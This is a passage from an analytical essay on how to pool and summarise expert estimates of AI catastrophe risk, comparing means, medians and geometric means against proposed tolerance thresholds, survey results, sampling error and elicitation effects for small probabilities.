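The rule also depends on people meaning exactly what they say about small probabilities. AI Impacts discusses the worry that some researchers who answer 5% mean something much smaller, perhaps 0.01%. If a fifth of respondents did this, correcting their answers would lower the arithmetic mean by one percentage point but divide the geometric mean by about 3.5.

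*Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that pooling with the geometric mean of odds can break the rule that probabilities of exclusive events add up. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One splits this into 9.9% for extinction and 0.1% for disempowerment without extinction, and the other does the reverse. The geometric mean of odds gives 10% for the whole catastrophe but 1.04% for each part, and the parts add up to only 2.1%. Arithmetic means give 5% for each part and 10% for the whole. An analyst could rescale the geometric results to add up to 10%, but then the pooled chance of extinction would depend on which other questions the survey included.

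The arithmetic mean is clearly justified when exactly one of the sources is right and we don't know which. The overall probability is then the average of the sources' probabilities, weighted by how likely each source is to be right. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds accept this and make an explicit exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one forecast that assumes advanced AI will come from today's methods and another that assumes it will come from emulating human brains. They would keep the geometric mean for people who have already weighed all the considerations and arguments, including one another's.

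Neither the mean nor the median is safe to use without knowing where the estimates came from. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which is far too high. Now suppose the same ten numbers are estimates of the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people calculated their estimates from the length of the sequence, while the tenth found the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. In that case even the arithmetic mean is too low.

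The right combined estimate can lie outside the range of the individual estimates. If two experts start from a 50% chance, find independent evidence and each arrive at 25%, their combined evidence justifies 10%. If they had started from 10% and each risen to 25%, it would justify 50%. Averaging gives 25% in both cases because it ignores where the experts started.

Averaging probabilities can also give the wrong answer when the quantity of interest isn't a single probability. If one expert puts an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, the mean is 5.05%, which implies an expected life of about 20 years. But if the two experts are equally likely to be right, the expected life is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, or 505 years. The safest procedure is to calculate the quantity of interest under each estimate and then average the results. The same applies to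 the tournament's annual risks, which is why putting their mean into the formula for 78 years gave too high a figure.

Whether the exception for rival models applies to the sceptics and the concerned group is a matter of judgement. Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Those sound like rival models, which favours the arithmetic mean. But participants had spent weeks on the subject and could summarise each other's arguments well, so their estimates should already reflect some doubt about their own worldview.

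If so, the sceptics must have very little doubt about their own view. A sceptic who accepts that the risk is 20% if the concerned group is right can give that possibility a credence of at most 0.6%, since anything more would push the overall estimate above 0.12%. An observer who reports 10% is in effect giving it 50%, and one who reports 1.7% is giving it about 8%. The choice of pooling rule is therefore largely a choice about how much to trust each side, and stating the weights directly would be clearer.

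### Disagreement between people and one person's uncertainty

Treating a survey's histogram as an epistemic distribution gives every respondent equal credence, but the mix of respondents depends on who organised the survey and who replied. The tournament had 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts because those were the people who signed up and stayed. An observer who trusts superforecasters more or less than AI experts on probabilities should weight their answers unequally, and will get a different mean and median.

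Weighting respondents equally also overstates the amount of evidence when they share sources. The answers of hundreds of people who have read the same few arguments aren't independent observations, and neither are the answers of 241 language models. In a Delphi study, such as the one of 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants see the group's answers and can revise their own, so the method itself produces some of the eventual agreement.

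Each answer also summarizes the respondent's own probability distribution. If every respondent reports the mean of that distribution and the observer trusts them all equally, the average of the answers equals the observer's mean, however uncertain each respondent is. If they report medians, the average can fall far below the observer's mean, as it did for the five analysts described earlier, who all answered 0.1% although the mean of their beliefs was 2.2%.

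A question that asks for "the probability" of one event should in principle elicit a mean, by the betting argument given earlier. But someone with a wide range in mind may instead report the value that seems most typical. Suppose that respondents report medians, that all the distributions are lognormal, and that uncertainty within individuals makes up half of the total variance in the logarithm of the risk. The spread of the survey answers would then reflect only the other half, so including the uncertainty within individuals would double $\sigma^2$ and square the ratio of mean to median. If the mean of the answers were three times their median, the ratio for the group's combined beliefs would be nine, as long as the risks stayed far enough below 100% for the lognormal formula to hold.

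## When the choice of statistic decides whether a risk passes a threshold

To apply a tolerance threshold, analysts compare it with a single estimate of the risk. If their uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, they must first choose between the median and the mean, and the choice changes the result only if the threshold lies between the two. The analyst with five equally credible values had a median of 0.1% and a mean of 2.2%. With a threshold of 2%, that risk is acceptable by the median but not by the mean. It is acceptable by both measures if the threshold is 5%, and unacceptable by both if the threshold is 0.05%.

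### How much uncertainty it takes

Suppose the distribution is lognormal and its median $m$ is $k$ times below the threshold, so that the threshold is $km$. The mean, $m e^{\sigma^2/2}$, exceeds the threshold when $\sigma^2/2 > \ln k$, or

$$\sigma > \sqrt{2 \ln k}.$$

For $k = 10$ this gives a sigma of 2.15 and an $R$ of about 1,200. So if someone's median is a tenth of the limit, their mean exceeds the limit once their 90% range spans a little over three orders of magnitude.

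| Median is below the threshold by a factor of | Sigma at which the mean reaches the threshold | R | Credence that the risk is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 48 | 72% |
| 3 | 1.48 | 130 | 77% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1,200 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 22,000 | 94% |

Failing a threshold on the mean can seem odd, as the last column shows. In the third row, the analyst is 86% sure that the true risk is tolerable, yet the mean is right at the limit.

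The lognormal formula includes impossible probabilities above 1, so for a threshold as high as 2%, the range must be wider than the formula implies. A logit-normal distribution with a median of 0.2% reaches a mean of 2% only when its 90% range runs from about 0.004% to 9.4%, a factor of 2,400. A log-uniform distribution with the same median needs a 90% range spanning a factor of about 3,300. With a narrower range, the median has to be closer to the threshold for the choice of statistic to matter. If the odds at the 95th percentile of a logit-normal distribution are 1,000 times the odds at the 5th, the mean exceeds a 2% threshold while the median does not for medians between about 0.3% and 2%.

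A quicker test doesn't require a curve. If an analyst has a credence of at least $q$ that the risk is at least $x$, the mean is at least $qx$. A 10% credence in a risk of 20% or more is therefore enough to fail a 2% limit on the mean, and so is a 4% credence in a risk of 50% or more. This holds however low the median and the rest of the distribution are.

The opposite reversal, where the median is above the threshold and the mean is below it, can happen only if the median is less than twice the threshold, because the mean is never less than half the median. It could happen if someone thinks the risk is probably 2.5% but might well be zero.

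### Proposed limits and their units

Most of the numeric limits in the AI debate come from individuals or from other industries. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in order to continue developing AI. Aaronson's own is 2%. The argument for a figure that high is that humanity already faces other threats to its survival, and AI might rescue us from them. Häggström doesn't give a number for his own limit, but puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

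Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked AI companies to show that they can keep the risk of losing control below one in 100 million per year. His figure is much lower than Aaronson's 2%, and it applies to each year, whereas Aaronson's has no deadline.

Papers on AI risk often borrow limits from nuclear power and aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the UK nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual rule in safety engineering is to reduce risks between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable. Both papers also cite the US aviation limit of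 one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely.

The nuclear limit applies to the risk each person faces. Extinction would kill everyone, so an extinction risk of one in 10,000 per year exposes each person to at least that much risk. AI would therefore have to meet the individual limit at a minimum. A limit written for extinction would presumably be much stricter. Guidelines for US dams, for instance, lower the tolerable probability as the number of potential deaths rises. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the deaths, one in 10,000 per year for one person would become one in 80 trillion for eight billion people. Nobody could show that any human activity meets such a standard, so simple scaling can't determine the right limit.

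Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend stating a limit as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability attached to a described scenario. To illustrate the format, they give a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, but they don't defend the number. Saeri and colleagues wrote in their Delphi study that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable".

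The next table converts these limits to common periods, assuming the risk is the same every year. It treats Aaronson's 2% as a limit for a century and the aviation limit as one for a plane that flies continuously.

| Limit | Harm | Per year | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Loss of control | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable | Death of a member of the public | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
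| US aviation | Loss of safe flight and landing | 0.0009% | 0.09% |
| UK nuclear, unacceptable | Death of a member of the public | 0.01% | 1% |
| Aaronson | Extinction | 0.02% | 2% |
| Delphi study | Over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm | 2.1% | 88% |
| Campos and colleagues' example | Damage to critical infrastructure | 10% | Over 99.99% |

The yearly figures span a factor of ten million. The severity of the harm explains little of that spread, because Aaronson would accept a higher yearly chance of extinction than the UK regulator accepts for the death of one person. Aaronson and Russell also don't specify which statistic should be compared with their numbers, whereas nuclear regulators generally compare mean estimates with their limits.

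### What AI developers commit to

AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly contain no numeric tolerance that anyone could compare with an estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that none expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came fairly close on severity, counting harm as severe if thousands of people were killed or gravely injured or if economic losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars, but it didn't give the probability of such harm that it would accept. For certain kinds of misuse, xAI named a severity of more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. No company documented a process for setting a tolerance.

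Companies rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Koessler and colleagues defend them for now because capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. They suggest that a company first choose a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and use those capabilities as the trigger for safeguards.

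The mean and the median can give different capability thresholds under that procedure. Suppose a company's uncertainty about the risk is equally wide at every level of capability, and its mean estimate is ten times its median. As models improve, the mean reaches the risk limit when the median is only a tenth of it. A company that uses the median to set its capability threshold will therefore allow more capable models before adding safeguards, and outsiders who see only the threshold can't tell which statistic the company used.

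Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. This is easier if companies can choose the statistic, since a company could report its experts' answers honestly and still cut its overall estimate by a factor of ten by switching from the mean to the median. Any rule that sets a numeric limit should therefore specify the statistic in advance.

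### From years to centuries

If a catastrophe has the same yearly risk $r$ throughout a period of $T$ years, its probability over the whole period is very close to

$$1 - e^{-rT}.$$

As with the tournament's forecasts, the median and every other percentile convert directly, because the formula keeps the possible values in the same order.

The mean doesn't convert this way, because the formula scales up low risks more than high ones. A yearly risk of 0.01% becomes about 1% over a century, 100 times as large. A yearly risk of 1% becomes 63%, only 63 times as large, because the catastrophe can happen only once.

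Take a log-uniform distribution for the yearly risk, from one in a million to 1%. Its median is 0.01%, which converts to 1% over a century. Its mean is 0.11%. Putting that mean into the formula gives 10.3% for a century, but the correct calculation converts each possible yearly risk first and then averages:

$$\frac{1}{\ln(b/a)} \int_a^b \frac{1 - e^{-100r}}{r} \, dr,$$

with $a$ = 0.000001 and $b$ = 0.01. A computer puts this at 8.6%.

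| Period | Median | Mean | Result of converting the yearly mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 years | 0.10% | 1.06% | 1.08% |
| 100 years | 1.0% | 8.6% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 31% | 66% |

The shortcut causes little error over ten years but a large one over a thousand. The gap between the mean and the median narrows as the period lengthens, from a factor of 11 over one year to about three over a thousand, so a given threshold is less likely to fall between them over a longer period.

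Changing the unit of time can change whether the mean exceeds a limit. For a known, constant risk, a limit of 0.1% per year is equivalent to 9.5% per century. The distribution above has a mean of 0.11% per year, which is above the yearly limit, but its mean over a century is 8.6%, which is below the century limit. The median is below both limits.

The two limits give different results because each year without a catastrophe makes the high values of $r$ less credible, which lowers the mean risk for the coming year. After 99 safe years it would be about 0.075%. The analyst's estimate exceeds the yearly limit at the start, before any safe years have counted against the high values, whereas the century limit averages over the safer years that might follow. A regulator who wants to limit the danger in every single year should use the yearly limit, even though the century limit seems equivalent.

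When an analyst starts from a mean for a long period, the error goes in the opposite direction and the converted figure is too low. If the risk is constant, the summit attendees' mean of 34% before 2100 seems to convert to 2.7% over five years. Because their answers differ, the true five-year mean must be higher, though it can't exceed about 6% because nobody answered above 95%. Both figures are below 10% over five years, the level that Saeri and colleagues linked to intolerable risk. Even a very worried group's estimate can fall below that level when the event is extinction or permanent disempowerment and the group expects much of the danger to arrive after this decade. Constant risk is a poor assumption for AI, but comparing a forecast for 2100 with a five-year limit requires some assumption about timing.

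### From one release to many

A limit can also apply to each decision separately. Häggström points out that if a company treats 2% as an acceptable chance of destroying the world with one model, the same reasoning applies to every later model, including those its competitors release. The chance that humanity survives $n$ such releases is $0.98^n$, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

For the total risk to stay at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06% if there were 35 releases, or 0.02% if there were 100. No single company can enforce a limit on the total, because it doesn't control how many models the others release.

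Accumulating risk is harder to see when developers measure a new model against a moving baseline. Ziosi and colleagues describe the growing use of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond that of something already available, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, every release can pass its test while the absolute risk rises.

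Häggström's calculation is exact if each release carries a 2% risk given that all earlier ones were safe. It overstates the total risk if 2% is the mean of an uncertain risk that all releases share. Suppose an analyst gives 90% credence to zero risk and 10% to a risk of 20% per release. The mean risk for the first release is 2%, but the total over any number of releases can't exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them carries any risk. The mean for the next release falls to 1.6% after one safe release and to about 0.2% after ten. The median is zero throughout, so a rule based on it would allow every release, however low the limit.

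That optimistic calculation assumes that safe releases are good evidence about later ones. Häggström doubts this, arguing that earlier models avoided disaster mostly because they weren't capable enough to cause one. If each new model poses a substantially different risk, we learn little from past safety, the mean can return to 2% with each release, and the total approaches Häggström's figure.

### Published estimates against the limits

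The table below compares the published estimates with Aaronson's 2%. The low statistic is the median where a survey median is available, and the geometric mean of odds where the analyst used that instead.

| Estimate | Low statistic | Mean | Verdict under a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates's simulation, steps independent | 1.6% (geometric mean of odds) | 9.65% | Passes on the geometric mean of odds, fails on the mean |
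| Bates's simulation, each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% (geometric mean of odds) | 17.3% | Fails on both |
| Forecasting tournament, all groups, zeros left out, 2022 | 1.0% (median) | 3.5% to 8.9% | Passes on the median, fails on the mean |
| Sceptics and concerned group, final medians pooled, 2023 | 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | 10.06% | Passes on the geometric mean of odds, fails on the mean |
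| AI researchers, general question, 2023 | 5% (median) | 16.2% | Fails on both |
| Language models, 2026 | 10.0% (median) | 10.2% | Fails on both |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% (median) | 34% | Fails on both |

In three of the seven rows, whether the risk exceeds the limit depends on the choice of statistic. The tournament is the clearest case, since its median is half the limit and its mean is well above the limit even at the bottom of the mean's possible range. Counting the seven forecasters who answered zero would lower that mean by only about 4%.

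Bates's first row passes on the geometric mean of odds but probably fails on the median, which is near 3% because about half of the simulated risks were below that. Even on the geometric mean of odds, the row fails if each respondent's answers are kept together.

None of these estimates describes exactly the event Aaronson had in mind. Bates asked about permanent disempowerment if someone builds AGI. The summit question covered all causes and counted disempowerment as well as extinction. If an attendee put the risk of disempowerment at 25% and of extinction at 1%, their estimate would exceed the limit in the table but not the one Aaronson stated.

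With a different limit, the choice of statistic would matter for different rows. At 3%, the first four rows all pass on the low statistic and fail on the mean. At 6%, the AI researchers' estimate also passes on one statistic and fails on the other, while the tournament's mean could fall on either side of the limit. At 30%, only the summit survey's result depends on the statistic, passing on the median and failing on the mean. The choice matters for at least one of these estimates at any limit between 1% and 17% or between 25% and 34%.

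Small changes to a distribution can also determine whether a risk exceeds a limit. The log-uniform distribution built earlier on Freitas Groff's reference classes has a median of 0.41%, below a 2% limit, and a mean of 2.2%, slightly above it. Lowering the bottom of the range to one in a million reduces the mean to 1.4%, which puts both statistics below the limit. When the mean is this close to the limit, an analyst shouldn't put much weight on which side it falls.

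The choice of statistic rarely changes whether an estimate passes Russell's limit, because nearly every estimate exceeds the limit on every statistic. Over the tournament's 78 years, one in 100 million per year adds up to 0.000078%. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is about 5,000 times that. Even the 5th percentile of the nonzero forecasts, 0.0000945%, is slightly above the limit, so roughly nine in ten participants gave forecasts that exceed it. The lowest group median in the tournament, the superforecasters' one in a million by 2030, is still 12 times the limit when spread over eight years.

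Bates's estimates don't cover a fixed period, so they can't be converted exactly to a yearly risk. But a total risk of 1.6% would have to be spread over 1.6 million years to meet Russell's standard.

An analyst also needs extraordinary confidence to pass Russell's limit on the mean. A one-in-a-million credence that the yearly risk is 1% is enough to bring the mean up to the limit. People can rarely justify being that sure of an argument, because the chance that it contains a mistake is usually greater than one in a million. The median requires much less confidence, since someone who is 51% sure that the risk is zero passes. With a limit this low, the choice of statistic could matter a great deal to a confident optimist, but few people in these surveys are optimistic enough for it to matter to them.

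The choice of statistic matters for only one of the two UK nuclear limits. As yearly risks, the tournament's nonzero forecasts had a geometric mean of 0.0055%, a median of 0.0129% and a mean of 0.120%. The geometric mean is below the "unacceptable" limit of 0.01%, the median is slightly above it and the mean is 12 times the limit. All three are more than 50 times the "broadly acceptable" level of 0.0001%.

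### A funder's 3%

Bates wrote the essay for a contest announced in 2022 by the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15% and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. It would have considered a new estimate below 7% or above 35% a major update, and it gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to shift its whole direction.

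The fund would have moved money to other causes if the risk were below this 3%, but nobody proposed using the figure to permit or forbid anything. The arithmetic is still the same as for a tolerance threshold, and the choice of statistic mattered even more. Bates's geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, falls below 3% and would have counted as a radical result. The mean from the same simulation, 9.65%, lies between 7% and 35% and wouldn't have counted as a major update. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean was 17.3%, close to the fund's original estimate.

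The fund had asked for the probability of a single event, which is the mean, by the betting argument. On that reading, the simulation gave the fund little reason to change its estimate. Bates's separate point, that a funder should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, still holds. It depends on the spread of the distribution, so no single statistic can support or refute it.

### The Delphi study's 10%

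The most widely reported comparison of AI risk with a threshold in 2026 comes from the Delphi study. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The researchers then averaged the points the experts gave to "catastrophic".

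| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

When the experts assumed that governments and companies would adopt cost-effective safeguards, five of the 24 risks remained above 10%, at 11% or 12% each. All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

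These are all means, but people tend to leave that out when they repeat them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a "one-in-five chance" that AI would acquire the ability to make dangerous weapons or do harm on a scale that could leave millions dead. A reader could easily think that is the typical expert's view. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the tails and differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe, so the means could be well above the typical answer.

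The paper reports no medians for these probabilities, but the earlier surveys suggest how far below the means they might be. A risk with a mean of 12% has a median below 10% if the mean is more than 1.2 times the median. That ratio was 1.4 among the summit attendees and 3.2 among the AI researchers, so the five risks with means above 10% despite safeguards might all have medians below 10%. The top risk without new safeguards has a mean of 21.5%, so its median would be below 10% if the ratio were more than 2.15. Its median could plausibly be above or below 10%, because 2.15 is between the two survey ratios.

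Means have a practical advantage here because the average points for the five levels of severity still add up to 100, whereas the medians generally wouldn't.

Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and "not an objective threshold", so it would be a mistake to treat it as the line between tolerable and intolerable risk. They add that small changes to the definitions of severity could move individual risks across it. They cite two sets of US guidelines on dam safety for the claim that a 10% risk would be intolerable. The paper attributes that judgement to "many" frameworks, while MIT's page about the project attributes it to "most established" ones. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, compares the 10% with standards in nuclear power and aviation.

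Whether the risk exceeds such standards depends partly on whether they limit the risk to each individual or to society as a whole. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% per year. If the catastrophe killed one million of the world's eight billion people at random, each person's chance of dying in it would be about 2.6 in a million per year. That lies between the UK nuclear regulator's two limits for an individual, far below "unacceptable" and a little above "broadly acceptable". The catastrophe might also be purely financial and kill nobody. Any argument that the risk is intolerable must therefore rely on the limits for society as a whole, which become stricter as the number of deaths rises.

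Under such limits, the choice between the mean and the median hardly matters. If the median for a risk were only 1% over five years, a tenth of the reference level, that would still be 0.2% per year. A society that rejects a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing one member of the public would presumably reject a risk of killing a million people when the yearly chance is 20 times as high. The choice of statistic may change how many of the 24 risks exceed 10%, but the limits that would make a mass-casualty risk intolerable are orders of magnitude lower than 10%.

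The 18 risks above 10% also can't simply be combined into an overall probability. MIT Sloan notes that the categories overlap and that the scenarios may interact. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they were largely different descriptions of the same few events, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. An analyst comparing the total with a limit would first have to determine how the risks are related, and that could change the result more than switching from the mean to the median.

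## How tail judgements and small samples move the mean

Suppose an analyst gives 95% credence to a world where advanced AI is easy to control and the risk of catastrophe is about 0.01%, and 5% to a world where control is very hard and the risk is 30%. The median is about 0.01% and the mean is about 1.5%. The second world accounts for over 99% of the mean.

The 5% credence in the second world is a judgement, and the analyst might as easily have said 2% or 10%, which would make the mean 0.6% or 3%. The mean exceeds Aaronson's 2% limit once that credence passes 6.6%, and few people could explain why they chose 5% and not 7%. The 30% is just as uncertain, and raising it to 45% would also push the mean over the limit. By contrast, if the probability of catastrophe in the first world were ten times higher, the mean would rise only from 1.5% to 1.6%, even though that world has 95% of the credence.

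The same problem arises when an analyst describes the uncertainty with a smooth curve. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is 7.4 times the median when sigma is 2 and 23 times the median when sigma is 2.5. The corresponding 90% ranges span factors of about 700 and 3,700, and an analyst who can't choose between them can't estimate the mean to within a factor of three. In their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues found that experts varied greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty.

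### Sampling error

Surveys and simulations estimate a mean by averaging a finite number of values. The standard error, which measures how much that average typically varies from one sample to the next, is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of the sample size.

For a lognormal distribution with median $m$, the average of the squared values is $m^2 e^{2\sigma^2}$, and the square of the mean is $m^2 e^{\sigma^2}$. The variance is the first minus the second, so

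$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{e^{\sigma^2} - 1}.$$

| Sigma | R | Standard deviation divided by mean | Standard error with 42 values, as a share of the mean | Standard error with 10,000 values | Values needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.3 | 20% | 1.3% | 170 |
| 2 | 720 | 7.3 | 113% | 7.3% | 5,400 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 90 | 1,400% | 90% | 810,000 |

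With a sample the size of Bates's survey, 42 values, the standard error is larger than the mean once sigma is 2. When sigma is 3, the standard error is still 90% of the mean even with 10,000 simulation draws.

An average of positive numbers can't fall below zero, so errors this large are lopsided. Most samples give an average that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high. Half of a lognormal's mean comes from values more than sigma standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and a sample with none of these values shows no sign that they are missing. When sigma is 2, they account for 2.3% of the credence, and 38% of samples of 42 contain none of them. When sigma is 3, they account for 0.13%, and 94% of such samples contain none.

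Fitting a lognormal to the sample and using the formula for its mean reduces the error. With 42 values and a sigma of 2, the result is typically within a factor of about 1.7 of the true mean. But this works only if the lognormal still fits far above the highest value in the sample, where there are no data to check the fit.

Because a probability can't exceed 1, the sampling error in its estimated mean is limited. If the mean probability is $\mu$, the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The standard deviation can therefore be 90 times the mean only if the mean is below about 0.012%, although a ratio that high can easily occur for quantities with no upper limit, such as financial damage. For a mean risk of 1%, a simulation with 10,000 draws has a standard error of at most a tenth of the mean.

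Sampling error is less of a concern in the larger surveys. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%, with a standard error that can't be much more than one percentage point. When Bates kept each of his 42 respondents' answers together, the mean was 17.3%, with a standard error of up to about six points. His 5,000 simulated sets of answers reduce the error from simulation but not the error from having only 42 people, because the simulation reuses their answers.

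A single high answer moves the mean most when the group is small and the other estimates are low. Suppose 99 of 100 respondents put the risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%. That one answer raises the mean by half a percentage point, from 0.1% to 0.6%. In a group of 29, the number of AI experts in the forecasting tournament, it would raise the mean by 1.7 points. If 1% of a large population would answer 50%, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, a 37% chance of including exactly one and a 26% chance of including two or more. The same survey could therefore easily produce a mean of 0.1%, 0.6% or 1.1%, with a median of 0.1% each time.

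The median is much steadier under resampling. For a lognormal with a sigma of 2, the median of 42 values is usually within a factor of 1.5 of the true median. In a large sample of size $n$, its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2 f(m)\sqrt{n}},$$

where $f(m)$ is the density at the median, so the length of the tails doesn't matter. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament announcement was surprised by the narrow 95% intervals around the median forecasts of total extinction risk, whose upper limits were only two to five times the lower ones. Another pointed out that forecasters round their answers, which piles them up near the median and makes the interval narrower still.

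### Asking people about very small probabilities

A larger sample doesn't help if people's answers don't match their beliefs. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, which analyses a long-running survey of older Americans, found that answers on a scale from 0 to 100 cluster heavily at multiples of five and ten. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. Many people therefore try to be precise about small chances, but a scale of whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%.

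An answer of zero may mean that the respondent thinks the event is impossible, or that they think its probability is too small to bother with. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people how likely they were to catch swine flu, and to die of it if they did. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% got a follow-up question with more options in that range. Fewer people then answered zero, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour, so at least some of the original zeros had been rounded down.

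The options on a scale can also change answers that are well above 1%. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan showed 191 young adults 32 descriptions of fictional psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. About half used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale that began with "less than 1 chance in 1,000", offered several more options below 10% and ended at "greater than 40%".

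| Group | Mean probability, steps of ten | Mean probability, scale with small options | Answers of 10% or less, steps of ten | Answers of 10% or less, scale with small options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, mostly students | 44% | 12% | 11% | 68% |
| Forensic clinicians | 41% | 19% | 20% | 49% |

The second row comes from a repeat with 137 forensic clinicians and eight of the descriptions. Professional experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Both groups ranked the patients in almost the same order on either scale, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.99. The clinicians also called about a third of the patients dangerous whichever scale they used. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the probabilities as positions on a rating scale, so only the order of their answers was meaningful. This is a problem when comparing such estimates with a tolerance threshold,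 because the comparison depends on the numbers themselves.

The shifts can be far larger for rarer events. In an experiment with 207 people, the median estimate of the chance of parenting sextuplets was about one in 100 on a linear scale and one in 100,000 on a scale with a "magnifying glass" that spread out the range from 0% to 1% logarithmically. Estimates for common events, such as catching a cold, didn't change. But *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from IMI PROTECT, a European project on the safety of medicines, warns that magnified scales are themselves associated with seeing rare events as less likely.

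The public survey that accompanied the forecasting tournament produced a much larger shift for AI. College graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, they saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, before giving their answer as "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million.

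The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and giving others the "1 in X" format with only common events as examples. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because in the experiment with the magnifying glass, a "1 in x" scale was the least reliable of the four formats and matched people's own rankings of the events least well. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but a reader replied that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would greatly change the published estimates.

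In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) writes that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until asked to think about it, and then overestimate it. The institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, then narrowing the estimate.

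These errors affect the mean and the median differently. Suppose 60 out of 100 people believe the risk is 0.01% and 40 believe it is 10%. If the 60 round up to 1%, the median rises from 0.01% to 1%, while the mean only rises from 4.0% to 4.6%. If they round down to zero, the median becomes zero and the mean hardly changes. But if all 100 believe the risk is 0.01% and 20 of them round up to 1%, the mean rises to 0.2%, about 21 times too high, and the median stays correct. Rounding small answers therefore distorts the mean badly only when nobody has a high estimate. A question format that turned the 10% answers into 0.1% would distort the mean much more.

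### The optimizer's curse

Estimates of AI risk may also be too high if AI drew attention because its estimated risk was higher than that of other threats. Suppose threat A has a true risk of 0.25% and threat B has a true risk of 1%. An analyst who estimates A at 2% and B at 1.1% will rank A first, at eight times its true risk. Underestimates tend to go unnoticed, because an underestimated threat seldom ranks first. This tendency for the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high is called the optimizer's curse.

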